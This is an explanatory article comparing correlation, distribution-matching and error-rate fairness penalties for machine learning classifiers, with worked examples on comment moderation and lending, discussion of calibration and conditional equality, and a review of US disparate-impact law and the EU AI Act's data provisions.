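# Correlation penalties for fair machine learning, compared with distribution-matching and error-rate penalties

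## What a fairness penalty is and the three kinds compared

Fair machine learning is the study of how to build statistical models whose decisions do not disadvantage people for belonging to a group. A common tool is the fairness penalty, an extra term in the quantity that training minimises. The term grows as the model's outputs differ more between groups, for example between men and women, so training pushes the difference down. Researchers have proposed many such terms based on different definitions of this difference, and a model can do perfectly by one definition and badly by another.

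### A classifier and its errors

Suppose a website receives more comments than its moderators can read. To remove the abusive ones, it trains a classifier, a model that sorts items into two categories, on comments that people have already rated. A rated comment's true label is positive if the raters found it abusive and negative if they did not. The classifier gives each new comment a score, usually a probability, and the site removes every comment that scores above a threshold, say 0.8. A bank can refuse loans in the same way, with default as the positive label.

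The "true" label may itself be only an estimate. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice*, describe a Google classifier that triggers action against content that breaches a product policy. They assumed that their human raters gave an unbiased estimate of the true label, but acknowledged that this was difficult to evaluate.

A sensitive attribute is a characteristic such as sex, race or age on which the model's outputs should not depend, or should depend only in permitted ways. The base rate of a group is the share of its members, or of their comments, whose true label is positive. Suppose the site receives 1,000 comments from each of two groups, and 100 are abusive in group 0 and 200 in group 1, so the base rates are 10% and 20%. The classifier catches 80% of the abusive comments in both groups. An abusive comment that stays up is a false negative,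 so the false negative rate is 20% in both groups. The classifier also removes 45 of the 900 acceptable comments in group 0 and 80 of the 800 in group 1. These removals are false positives, and the false positive rates are 5% and 10%, so an acceptable comment from group 1 is twice as likely to be removed as one from group 0.

Deleting the sensitive attribute from a model's inputs is not a reliable remedy for unfairness, because other features usually reveal the attribute. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls such features redundant encodings. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States. One such signal reveals little, but a model can combine the many signals in a browsing history into a fairly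 accurate guess. A developer who wants a model to depend less on the attribute therefore has to measure that dependence and train the model to reduce it, which requires a definition of equality.

### Three definitions of equality

$Y$ is the true label, $\hat{Y}$ is the decision (1 if the score exceeds the threshold, 0 otherwise), and $A$ is a sensitive attribute with value 0 or 1.

Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive decisions across groups, whatever the true labels:

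$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)$$

The comment classifier fails this test, since it removes 125 comments from group 0 (12.5%) and 240 from group 1 (24%). A perfectly accurate classifier would also fail it, because the two groups have different base rates.

Equal opportunity takes the true label into account. Among people whose true label merits the favourable outcome, it requires equal chances of receiving that outcome in every group. Hardt and colleagues, who introduced the criterion, wrote $Y=1$ for the advantaged label, such as repaying a loan:

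$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=1)$$

Equalized odds, from the same paper, extends the requirement to both true labels, and so demands equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=1), \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

The formula for equal opportunity changes when a positive prediction brings harm. On the comment site, the people who merit the favourable outcome are the authors of acceptable comments, whose label is $Y=0$, and equal opportunity then means equal false positive rates. Beutel and colleagues use the term in this sense. So do Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, also at Google, who measure departures from it by the false positive rate gap:

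$$\left| P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, A=1) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, A=0) \right|$$

For the comment classifier, this gap is 0.05. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, keep the original formula and compare true positive rates. Both teams ran experiments on Adult, a dataset of census records, but their "equal opportunity" results measure two different error rates. *Classification* describes the switch in the meaning of "positive" as "a frequent source of terminological confusion".

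### The objective

Ordinary training looks for the model $f$ with the smallest main loss, a measure of how far its scores lie from the true labels. A fairness penalty adds one term:

$$\min_f \; L_{\text{main}}(f) + \lambda \, L_{\text{fair}}(f)$$

λ is the penalty weight. Suppose one model has a main loss of 0.30 and a penalty of 0.10, while another has a main loss of 0.32 and a penalty of 0.02. When λ is 0.1, the total losses are 0.310 and 0.322, so training favours the more accurate model. When λ is 1, they are 0.40 and 0.34, so training favours the more equal model. The totals match when λ is 0.25.

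A developer could instead fix the largest acceptable gap and minimise the main loss within that limit. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) restates a lemma by Menon and Williamson that each of four standard fairness constraints is equivalent to a penalised problem for a suitable λ. In practice the developer has to find that λ, and Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, prefer hard limits partly because the search takes a lot of computation.

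The second term can be one of three kinds of penalty. A correlation penalty is the absolute or squared Pearson correlation between the scores and the sensitive attribute. A distribution-matching penalty measures how much the groups' whole score distributions differ, and is zero only when they are identical. An error-rate penalty measures the difference between the groups' false positive or false negative rates at the threshold in use. Because gradient descent cannot work with a yes-or-no decision that jumps from 0 to 1, an error-rate penalty replaces the decision with a smooth function called a surrogate.

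### Two choices behind every penalty

Defining one of these penalties requires two separate decisions: which examples to compare and what about them must be equal.

A fairness penalty can compare the groups on all examples or only on those with the same true label. On the comment site, a developer could compare all 1,000 comments from group 0 with all 1,000 from group 1, which is in the spirit of demographic parity. For equal opportunity, the developer would instead compare the 900 acceptable comments from one group with the 800 from the other.

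A fairness penalty can push groups toward equal average scores, equal score distributions, or equal decision rates at the threshold. A correlation penalty targets the averages. When the attribute has two values, its covariance with the score (the correlation before scaling) equals the gap between the groups' mean scores multiplied by the two groups' shares of the data, so the correlation is zero exactly when the mean scores are equal. Khatti and colleagues give this identity for training samples, and *FairITR* (2026), a method for assigning people to treatments, relies on it when adding squared covariances to its training loss.

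Requiring the whole distribution to match is a much stronger condition. Hardt and colleagues point out that if the score is independent of the attribute among people with the same true label, so is every decision made by applying a single threshold to it. The error rates then match at 0.8 and also at 0.3, a threshold the site may never use. A penalty on the decision rate applies only at the threshold in use. Matching distributions guarantees matching averages and matching decision rates, but neither of those guarantees the other.

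| What must be equal | Everyone compared | Only examples with the same true label compared |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | Correlation penalty | Conditional correlation penalty |
| Whole score distribution | Distribution-matching penalty on all examples | Distribution-matching penalty within one true label |
| Decision rate at the threshold | Penalty on the demographic parity gap | Error-rate penalty |

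The gap in the bottom-left entry is closely related to the error-rate penalty. Khatti and colleagues build smooth surrogates for this gap, but they use them as constraints on the model rather than as penalties.

Correlation penalties can serve equal error rates as well as demographic parity, as the right-hand column shows. Beutel and colleagues computed their correlation only on examples whose true label is negative. A false positive is such an example with a score above the threshold, so a penalty that brings the groups' average scores on these examples closer together also acts indirectly on false positive rates. *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of training-time fairness methods, lists equal average scores on these examples as a separate criterion called "balance for negative class".

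Prost and colleagues then kept the comparison among true negatives but replaced the correlation with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a kernel-based distance between two sets of samples. Their experiments are useful because a difference in results between the two penalties cannot come from a difference in whom they compare.

Liu and colleagues divide the field differently, into penalties that match prediction statistics across groups, penalties that align the network's internal representations of the groups, and penalties that reduce the dependence between predictions and the attribute. They place the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a kernel-based measure of dependence, in the third family. But when the attribute has two values, the score is independent of it exactly when both groups have the same score distribution. HSIC therefore belongs in the middle row of the table,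 next to MMD, even though its formula looks quite different.

### Why the penalty acts during training

A developer can intervene before training by transforming the data, during training, or after training by adjusting the decisions. Adjusting the decisions is in many ways the easiest, because it requires no retraining. Hardt and colleagues take a trained score and choose a separate threshold for each group, with some randomisation where equalized odds requires it. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) notes that one shared threshold typically cannot satisfy demographic parity or equal error rates, so separate thresholds are the natural repair. On the comment site, a higher threshold for group 1 could cut its wrongful removals from 80 to 40 and its false positive rate to 5%, but it would leave more of that group's abusive comments in place. According to *Classification*, adjusting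 thresholds is close to optimal when the underlying score is close to the best possible one. Threshold adjustment is a strong alternative to any penalty when the developer has the attribute and may use it.

Separate thresholds require each person's demographic attribute at the moment of decision, and developers often don't have it. In the system that Beutel and colleagues describe, only a small number of users had shared their demographic information. The team could use those records for training and offline evaluation, but not for live decisions. Prost and Beutel (2020), in *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework*, give privacy policies as one reason the attribute may be unavailable, and add that some users decline to identify themselves or later delete the data. Research datasets have the same gaps. Han and colleagues tested methods on the Jigsaw collection of toxic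 comments, only part of which is labeled for identities such as gender and race.

Even a developer who knows the attribute may not be allowed to set separate thresholds for each group, because some laws prohibit explicitly treating people differently by group. In the United States, section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

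A penalty requires less information about the sensitive attribute, because the main loss uses the whole training set and the fairness term needs only the examples for which the developer knows the attribute. TensorFlow's *MinDiff Requirements*, the guide to Google's software for such penalties, describes how to equalise false positive rates. The developer adds two sets to the original training data, one of true negatives from the sensitive group and one of true negatives from outside it, and uses them only in the penalty. To equalise false negative rates, the developer uses true positives instead. The guide reports good results with 5,000 examples in each set. The finished model does not need the sensitive attribute as an input, and the site applies one threshold to everybody.

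Adversarial training is an alternative to penalties. It trains a second model to predict the attribute from the first model's output or internal representation, and trains the first model to prevent accurate predictions. Google's researchers started with this method, but Prost and Beutel found that it too often caused models to degenerate during training. They moved to penalties because product teams could use them more easily.

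Developers add a fairness penalty during training, so they need access to the raw data and the training pipeline. A lender that buys its credit scores from an outside firm therefore cannot add a penalty to the model that produces them. The penalty also relies on examples from people whose sensitive attribute the developer knows. TensorFlow's guide recommends that these examples be representative of the model's users, which is hard to ensure when users choose whether to disclose the attribute.

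## Choosing whether to compare everyone or only people with the same true outcome

A developer should decide whom to compare before choosing a penalty, because that decision can change the result of any of the three kinds. Even a model that never makes a mistake can get a large penalty when everyone is compared, but it gets none when only people with the same true outcome are compared.

### The perfect predictor

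Suppose a bank has records of two groups of 1,000 borrowers. In group 1, 300 people defaulted, and in group 0, 100 did. A perfect predictor gives a score of 1 to everyone who defaults and 0 to everyone who repays, so its mean score is 0.3 in group 1 and 0.1 in group 0. The groups are equal in size, so the covariance between score and group is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. The standard deviation is 0.5 for the group variable and 0.4 for the score, since 20% of all borrowers default. The correlation is therefore:

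$$\frac{0.05}{0.5 \times 0.4} = 0.25$$

A correlation penalty over everyone moves this model's scores away from the true outcomes. If the main loss is squared error and the model is flexible enough, any positive penalty weight has this effect. Near the perfect scores, a small change can lower the correlation roughly in proportion to its size while barely affecting the main loss. Training will therefore lower the scores of some defaulters in group 1 and raise those of some reliable borrowers in group 0.

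To reach demographic parity, the bank has to refuse the same number of people from each group, which means making at least 200 mistakes. If it refuses 100 from each, it lends to 200 people in group 1 who will default. If it refuses 300 from each, it turns away 200 people in group 0 who would have repaid. If it refuses 200 from each, it makes 100 mistakes of each kind, which creates gaps in error rates that the perfect predictor did not have. The false positive rate, the share of reliable borrowers whom the bank refuses, is then 11% in group 0 and zero in group 1, while the false negative rate is zero in group 0 and 33% in group 1.

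However, a penalty that compares only people with the same true label has nothing to correct. All 1,600 people who repay have a score of 0 and all 400 who default have a score of 1, whatever their group. Within each label, the groups therefore have the same average score, score distribution and error rate.

The right comparison depends on the application. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) surveys definitions of fairness and lists features of an application that should guide the choice, including whether a reliable true label exists, whether base rates differ, how serious mistakes are, and whether the developer must comply with a regulation.

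### The case for comparing everyone

A perfect predictor reproduces any errors in its labels, and some labels record past discrimination. Courts use models that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, but police records show arrests rather than crimes. Suppose 200 people out of 1,000 reoffend in each of two groups, and police arrest 150 of them in a heavily patrolled group and 100 in the other. A model that predicts arrests perfectly has error rates of zero against the recorded labels, so a penalty that compares only people with the same recorded label is also zero. But the model flags 15% of one group and 10% of the other, even though both reoffend equally often. A penalty that compares everyone would bring the two rates together, which in this case would better reflect the groups' equal rates of reoffending.

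Makhlouf and colleagues describe several real systems with this problem. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool for screening reports of child maltreatment relied partly on calls to a hotline, and callers reported non-white families at a much higher rate than white families. Another model predicted patients' future health spending from their past spending, and was biased against African Americans because they had spent less on health services. At St. George's Hospital Medical School in London, a program for screening applicants learned from earlier decisions by human staff, who had rejected applications with spelling and grammar mistakes. The program associated race, birthplace and address with rejection, and continued to do so after non-native speakers' English had improved. Equalizing error rates measured against those old decisions would not have protected the applicants.

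Comparing everyone also makes sense when representation is itself the goal. If a city wants its advertisements for public jobs to reach men and women equally, no "true label" determines who should see them. A third reason is that some legal rules compare selection rates across all applicants.

The main objection to parity is that base rates can differ for reasons other than bad labels. If the default rates really are 30% and 10%, parity makes the bank refuse people who would have repaid or lend to people who cannot repay, and those loans may harm the borrowers as well as the bank. Parity also doesn't restrict who gets the loans within each group. A bank could satisfy it by refusing the 200 riskiest applicants in one group and 200 random applicants in the other.

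Advocates of parity have a good answer to the second point. The main loss still rewards accuracy within each group, so a penalty will not normally lead to random selection, and a moderate penalty weight can narrow the gap without closing it. They answer the first point by arguing that the labels do not record the true outcomes, but this needs evidence. Full parity is the right correction only if biased labels account for the whole difference in base rates. If half of the difference is real, full parity overcorrects. A developer who suspects that the labels are biased should look for a measure that is not affected by the same bias, such as a survey of crime victims in place of arrests, or patients' illnesses in place of their spending. With a better label, the developer may not need to choose parity.

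### The case for comparing people with the same true label

When the labels are trustworthy and the harm comes from mistakes, it makes more sense to compare people with the same label. On the comment site, a commenter has a legitimate complaint if the site removes an acceptable comment, but not if it removes an abusive one. Beutel and colleagues compared false positive rates because those mistakes hurt their users directly. Under this comparison, a perfectly accurate model has no gap, so a developer can close the gap by improving the model.

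One objection is that the labels may be missing for the people the system treated worst. A bank sees whether a borrower repays only if it made the loan, so it cannot directly count the reliable applicants it refused. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge a related problem. Their evaluation covered the content already on the service, which depended on how well earlier versions of the system had worked, and they knew of no way to infer what users would have posted under a different system. A content site can at least send a random sample of comments to human raters, including comments the model would remove. To get similar labels, a lender would have to approve some applicants it expects to default, which is expensive.

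A deeper objection concerns calibration. A score is calibrated if it matches the observed default rate in both groups, so that 30% of people with a score of 0.3 default in each. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that when base rates differ, a calibrated score cannot give both groups the same average score among people who default and also the same average score among people who do not, unless prediction is perfect.

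The proof is short. Let $p$ be a group's base rate, $u$ the average score of its true negatives and $v$ the average score of its true positives. If the score is calibrated, the group's overall average score equals its base rate:

$$p = (1-p)\,u + p\,v = u + p\,(v-u)$$

Suppose both groups have the same $u$ and the same $v$. Subtracting the equation for group 0 from the one for group 1 gives:

$$p_1 - p_0 = (p_1 - p_0)(v - u)$$

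Since the base rates differ, $v - u$ must be 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so everyone whose true outcome is positive has a score of 1 and everyone whose true outcome is negative has a score of 0, which means the predictions are perfect.

Decisions at a threshold have the same problem. Suppose the bank refuses 80% of the people in each group who would default, and 80% of the people it refuses in each group would have defaulted. In group 1 it refuses 300 people, including 60 of the 700 who would have repaid, so its false positive rate is 8.6%. In group 0 it refuses 100 people, including 20 of the 900 who would have repaid, so the rate is 2.2%. A refusal predicts default equally well in both groups, but a person who would have repaid is almost four times as likely to be refused in group 1 as in group 0.

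This objection has less force when the penalty applies to only one true label. A calibrated score could average 0.05 among reliable borrowers in both groups. It would then have to average 0.55 among defaulters in group 0 and 0.88 among those in group 1, so the bank would recognise defaulters much less clearly in group 0. Equal opportunity allows this, though it is a real drawback. If the penalty compares everyone, a calibrated score cannot equalise the groups' averages in the bank's example. Each group's average equals its base rate, so the averages always differ by 0.2, however accurate the model is. Calibration is therefore at least as strong an argument against demographic parity.

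Whether calibration is worth keeping depends on how people use the score. A lender that sets interest rates from predicted default risk needs the probabilities to be right in each group. A comment site that only compares the score with a threshold can give up calibration to equalise wrongful removals across groups. Beutel and colleagues argued that, for their own system, calibration is an important mathematical property but does not reflect what users experience.

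### Conditional equality

Two people with the same true label may differ in how hard they are to classify. For example, a thank-you note and a sarcastic insult between friends are both acceptable comments, but the insult is harder to classify correctly. If one group writes more of these insults, its false positive rate will be higher even if the model handles each kind of comment identically for both groups.

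Beutel and colleagues found this pattern in their data. Several human raters gave each item a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted an item as negative if the average was below a policy threshold. Among these negatives, the sensitive group had relatively more items close to the threshold, where the raters were less certain. The model also made more false positives on such items. The team therefore proposed "conditional equality", which compares false positive rates only among items with a similar average rating. Writing $R$ for that average, the condition is:

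$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, A=1, R=r) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, A=0, R=r) \quad \text{for every } r$$

To turn this into one number, the researchers take a weighted average of the gaps at each level of $R$:

$$\text{Gap} = \sum_r p_r \left[ P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, A=1, R=r) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, A=0, R=r) \right]$$

The weights $p_r$ can be equal, or they can reflect how common each level is in the group of interest. Equal weights are simple, but they can misrepresent a group whose items fall mostly at one level. Because the formula adds signed gaps, a positive gap at one level can cancel a negative gap at another, so it helps to look at each level separately.

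On the comment site, differences in difficulty could explain the whole gap in false positive rates. Suppose the site removes 1% of clearly acceptable comments and 19% of borderline ones, whichever group wrote them.

| Acceptable comments | Group 0 | Wrongly removed | Group 1 | Wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 700 | 7 | 400 | 4 |
| Borderline | 200 | 38 | 400 | 76 |
| Total | 900 | 45 (5%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |

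The ordinary gap is 5 percentage points and the conditional gap is zero. In the Google data, when the researchers took the ratings into account, differences in difficulty explained only part of the gap.

Beutel and colleagues argue that if humans are unsure whether an item breaks the policy, a model's mistake is understandable too. This justifies accepting a conditional gap of zero only if the raters are unbiased. If they are unsure because they do not know group 1's dialect, their uncertainty is part of the unfairness, and conditioning on it hides the problem. Even with a conditional gap of zero, commenters in group 1 still lose twice as large a share of their acceptable comments.

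Conditioning on other variables raises the same difficulty. Beutel and colleagues considered conditioning on the purpose for which people used the product. The measure would then allow a model to make more errors on one use than on another, even if one group preferred the use with more errors. They also note that research on reoffending has conditioned on prior convictions, which may depend on where police patrol. In the extreme, a developer could condition on every input to the model. If those inputs exclude the attribute, two people with identical inputs get identical scores, so every such model would pass, including a very unfair one.

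Developers cannot determine from statistics alone which variables are legitimate to condition on. They can reasonably ask whether a variable measures something that should affect the decision, and whether the group difference in it could come from the same discrimination they are trying to remove. Each extra variable also divides the data into smaller cells, which is a serious constraint when few users have disclosed the sensitive attribute. Beutel and colleagues tried to improve both the ordinary gap and the conditional one. Reporting both is safer because readers can then judge the explanation for themselves.

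### What US law measures

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Since 1971 the Supreme Court has interpreted it to cover disparate impact, in which a neutral practice disproportionately excludes one group, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, sets out the three steps of a disparate-impact claim. The worker first shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less impact.

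For the first step, federal agencies have a rule of thumb, the "four-fifths rule", in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978 (EEOC, 2024). Agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. A smaller difference can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small. The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnicity, but not age or disability.

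The four-fifths rule compares selection rates among all applicants, whatever their true outcomes, so a perfect predictor can fail it. Suppose a hiring test correctly identifies the 30% of applicants in group 1 and the 10% in group 0 who would fail in the job. It selects 70% of group 1 and 90% of group 0, a ratio of 0.78. To reach 0.80, the employer would have to select 72% of group 1, which is still well below the 90% needed for full parity. The rule is the first step of the legal analysis. True outcomes matter at the second step, where the employer could defend the test by showing how well it predicts job performance.

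The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact rules. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies not to enforce them, according to Insurance Journal's *USDOT Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for recipients of federal money. The Transportation Department followed in June 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission has given up such cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

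The Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion on June 9, 2026. It acknowledged that the Uniform Guidelines were still in effect but called them unconstitutional, saying they pressure employers to make decisions based on race. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed them from its hiring regulations. The EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

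None of these steps changes Title VII. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims under it, as the National Law Review points out, so an employer cannot safely ignore selection rates. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the doctrine in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* as one of the few existing ways to hold employers accountable for automated hiring.

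The opinion could also affect penalties at the third step of a claim, where a rejected applicant might offer a model trained with a fairness penalty as the less discriminatory alternative. Under the guidelines, an employer should prefer the procedure with less adverse impact when two are "substantially equally valid". The Office of Legal Counsel would require the alternative to be equally effective, taking cost into account, and would side with the employer if that is reasonably debatable. On that reading, a penalised model that lost even a little accuracy would probably not qualify.

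### Whether a developer may use the attribute in training

US law has not settled whether an employer may train a hiring model with a penalty based on race or sex. The finished model looks like equal treatment because it does not take race or sex as an input. But the developer has used that information to choose the model's parameters, in order to change how the groups fare.

The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. It draws on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled against the city because it lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for expecting to lose a disparate-impact case. One important difference is that a developer sets a penalty before anyone applies, whereas New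 Haven took promotions away from people who had already passed the exam. The Office's opinion does not discuss machine learning, and courts are free to disagree with it.

Other relevant law is mixed. The Supreme Court's *Weber* and *Johnson* decisions allowed some voluntary affirmative action plans. The EEOC rescinded its guidelines on such plans in the summer of 2026, but J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes that this did not reverse the decisions. But the 1991 ban on separate cutoff scores also forbids employers to "otherwise alter the results" of employment tests by race or sex, and a court might apply those words to a penalised scoring model.

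A penalty over everyone is probably more exposed to these challenges, because it directly targets the groups' selection rates. An employer could defend a penalty applied only among people with the same true outcome as a way to make the test equally accurate for all applicants, although this penalty uses the same sensitive data.

European law addresses access to the data more directly. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, added Article 4a to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and deleted the earlier provision in Article 10(5). Providers of high-risk systems, which include many hiring and credit-scoring tools, may "exceptionally" process special categories of personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. These data include ethnicity, religion and health, but not sex or age. The article extends the permission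 to other AI systems when the bias could affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

The conditions are strict. The provider must be unable to do the job effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must restrict access, use protections such as pseudonymisation, keep the data from other parties, and record why it needed them. It must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. Deletion could be awkward for a team that needs the attribute every month to retrain its model. Article 4a is already in force, but the main obligations for many high-risk systems will not apply until 2027 or 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

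Article 4a appears to cover correcting bias during training, so a European developer has a clearer legal basis than an American developer for using ethnicity in a penalty. But the article does not specify how to measure bias, and a model trained with permitted data may not comply with EU equality law. The developer still has to justify the choice between comparing everyone and comparing only people with the same true label.

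## How the correlation penalty is computed and what it did in production

The correlation penalty measures the difference between groups in a form that training can reduce, and it is the simplest of the three kinds of penalty to compute. It grew out of a 2015 method that limited the covariance between a sensitive attribute and a classifier's output. Google later used the penalty in a content classifier and a recommender system.

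### From a covariance limit to a correlation penalty

In *Fairness Constraints*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015) wanted classifiers that would satisfy the four-fifths rule, or a stricter version of it, without taking the sensitive attribute as an input. They worked with models such as logistic regression, which draw a boundary through the data and label everyone on one side positive. The rule is hard to write directly into training because the ratio of selection rates changes only when somebody crosses the boundary. A small adjustment that moves nobody across leaves the ratio unchanged, so an optimiser has no direction to follow.

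They therefore replaced the ratio with the covariance between the attribute and each person's signed distance from the boundary, which is positive on one side and negative on the other. If person $i$ has attribute $a_i$ and signed distance $d_i$, and $\bar{a}$ is the average of the attribute over all $N$ people, the covariance is:

$$\text{Cov}(a, d) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (a_i - \bar{a})\, d_i$$

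In a linear model, the distance is a weighted sum of the person's features, so the covariance changes smoothly with the weights. Training under a limit on the covariance remains a convex problem, so any minimum the optimiser finds is the best one. Zafar and colleagues minimised the ordinary loss while keeping the covariance between $-c$ and $c$ for a chosen limit $c$. In a second version, they minimised the absolute covariance while letting the loss rise by at most a chosen percentage. They designed this version with the "business necessity" defence in mind, which they read as allowing an employer to keep some disparity to protect performance, but only the smallest amount possible.

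Zafar and colleagues tested the method on the 45,222 people in Adult, with sex as the attribute, and on 41,188 customers in a bank's marketing records, with age as the attribute. On both datasets, a tighter limit on the covariance brought the groups' selection rates closer together, and the rates were equal when the covariance reached zero. On Adult, more women and fewer men received the positive prediction, whereas on the bank data, the classifiers only withdrew positive predictions from young and old customers who had previously received them. Zafar and colleagues acknowledged that they had observed the link between covariance and selection rates only in experiments. They thought an exact relationship would be hard to derive because it depends on the classifier and the data.

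*Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (2016), a companion paper by the same team, applied the idea to error rates. It replaced each person's distance from the boundary with a quantity that is zero for everyone the model classifies correctly. When the goal is to equalise false positive rates, this quantity is nonzero only for false positives and measures how far each one lies on the wrong side of the boundary. In a test on artificial data, an ordinary logistic regression was 85% accurate, with a false positive rate of 25% in one group and 6% in the other. Tightening the limit on covariance brought the two rates closer together but steadily reduced accuracy. The constraint is not convex, so the team needed a more specialised solver.

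The second method averages over everyone in each group, so when base rates differ, the covariance can be nonzero even if the false positive rates are equal. Suppose the comment site has 1,000 comments from each group, of which 900 are acceptable in group 0 and 800 in group 1. With a false positive rate of 5% in both groups, it wrongly removes 45 comments from group 0 and 40 from group 1. If these mistakes lie equally far past the boundary in both groups, the covariance is not zero. Computing the covariance on acceptable comments alone avoids this problem.

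Beutel and colleagues described Zafar's covariance as a simplification of comparing the groups' whole score distributions, and adapted it to a neural network. They replaced the distance from the decision boundary with the model's score, and divided the covariance by the two standard deviations to get a correlation. They then added the absolute value of the correlation to the training loss instead of setting a hard limit on it.

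### The calculation on one batch

Neural networks usually train on small samples of the data, called batches, and adjust their weights after each one. The developer therefore computes the correlation afresh on every batch. For $n$ examples with scores $s_i$ and attributes $a_i$, the Pearson correlation is:

$$r = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - \bar{s})(a_i - \bar{a})}{\sigma_s\,\sigma_a}$$

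Here $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{a}$ are the batch averages, and $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_a$ are the standard deviations. The calculation has five steps:

1. Select the examples for which the developer knows the sensitive attribute. For a conditional correlation penalty, keep only those with the chosen true label.
2. Centre the data by subtracting the average score from each score and the average attribute from each attribute value.
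3. Multiply each centred score by the centred attribute of the same example, and average the products. This gives the covariance.
4. Divide by the two standard deviations.
5. Take the absolute value, multiply it by the penalty weight λ, and add the result to the main loss.

Step 3 has to multiply each pair of deviations before adding the results. Beutel and colleagues printed a formula that instead multiplies two separate sums, one over the scores and one over the attribute. Deviations from an average always add up to zero, so code that centred the data and then followed this formula would give every model a penalty of zero. The formula is presumably a misprint, since their penalty worked.

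Suppose a batch contains eight acceptable comments:

| Group | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.3 |

The average score is 0.25 and the average attribute is 0.5. The comment with a score of 0.5 is above the average score by 0.25 and above the average attribute by 0.5, so the product of its differences is 0.125. The average of this product over all eight comments is 0.025. The standard deviations are 0.112 for the scores and 0.5 for the attribute, so the correlation is 0.025 / (0.112 × 0.5), or about 0.45. If λ is 0.2, the penalty adds 0.09 to the loss.

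The derivative of the correlation with respect to a single score shows how training responds:

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial s_i} = \frac{1}{n\,\sigma_s}\left[\frac{a_i - \bar{a}}{\sigma_a} - r\,\frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s}\right]$$

The first term in the brackets comes from the covariance. It pushes scores down in the group with the higher average and up in the other group. Wang, Wang and Liu (2022), in *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints*, write the covariance as an average of separate contributions, $(a_i - \bar{a})\,s_i$, one per example. The push is therefore the same for everyone in a group. An acceptable comment with a score of 0.01 gets as strong a push as one with a score of 0.79, although only the second is close to removal at a threshold of 0.8. Members of a small group get a stronger push than everyone else, 19 times as strong if the group makes up 5%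 of the batch.

The second term appears because the correlation has the spread of the scores in its denominator. In both groups, the term raises scores above the average and lowers those below it, which increases the spread.

Beutel and colleagues used the absolute value of the correlation, but a developer can also square it. The absolute value's gradient with respect to the correlation stays the same size until the correlation reaches zero and then changes sign, so training tends to hover around zero. The square's gradient is proportional to the correlation, so it shrinks as the correlation approaches zero.

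The correlation is undefined when every example in a batch belongs to the same group, because $\sigma_a$ is zero and the formula divides zero by zero. The same happens if all the scores in the batch are identical. Most software returns "not a number", and the next update spreads that value through the model's weights. Single-group batches are common when one group is small. If a group makes up 5% of the data, a random batch of 32 examples contains none of its members about 19% of the time.

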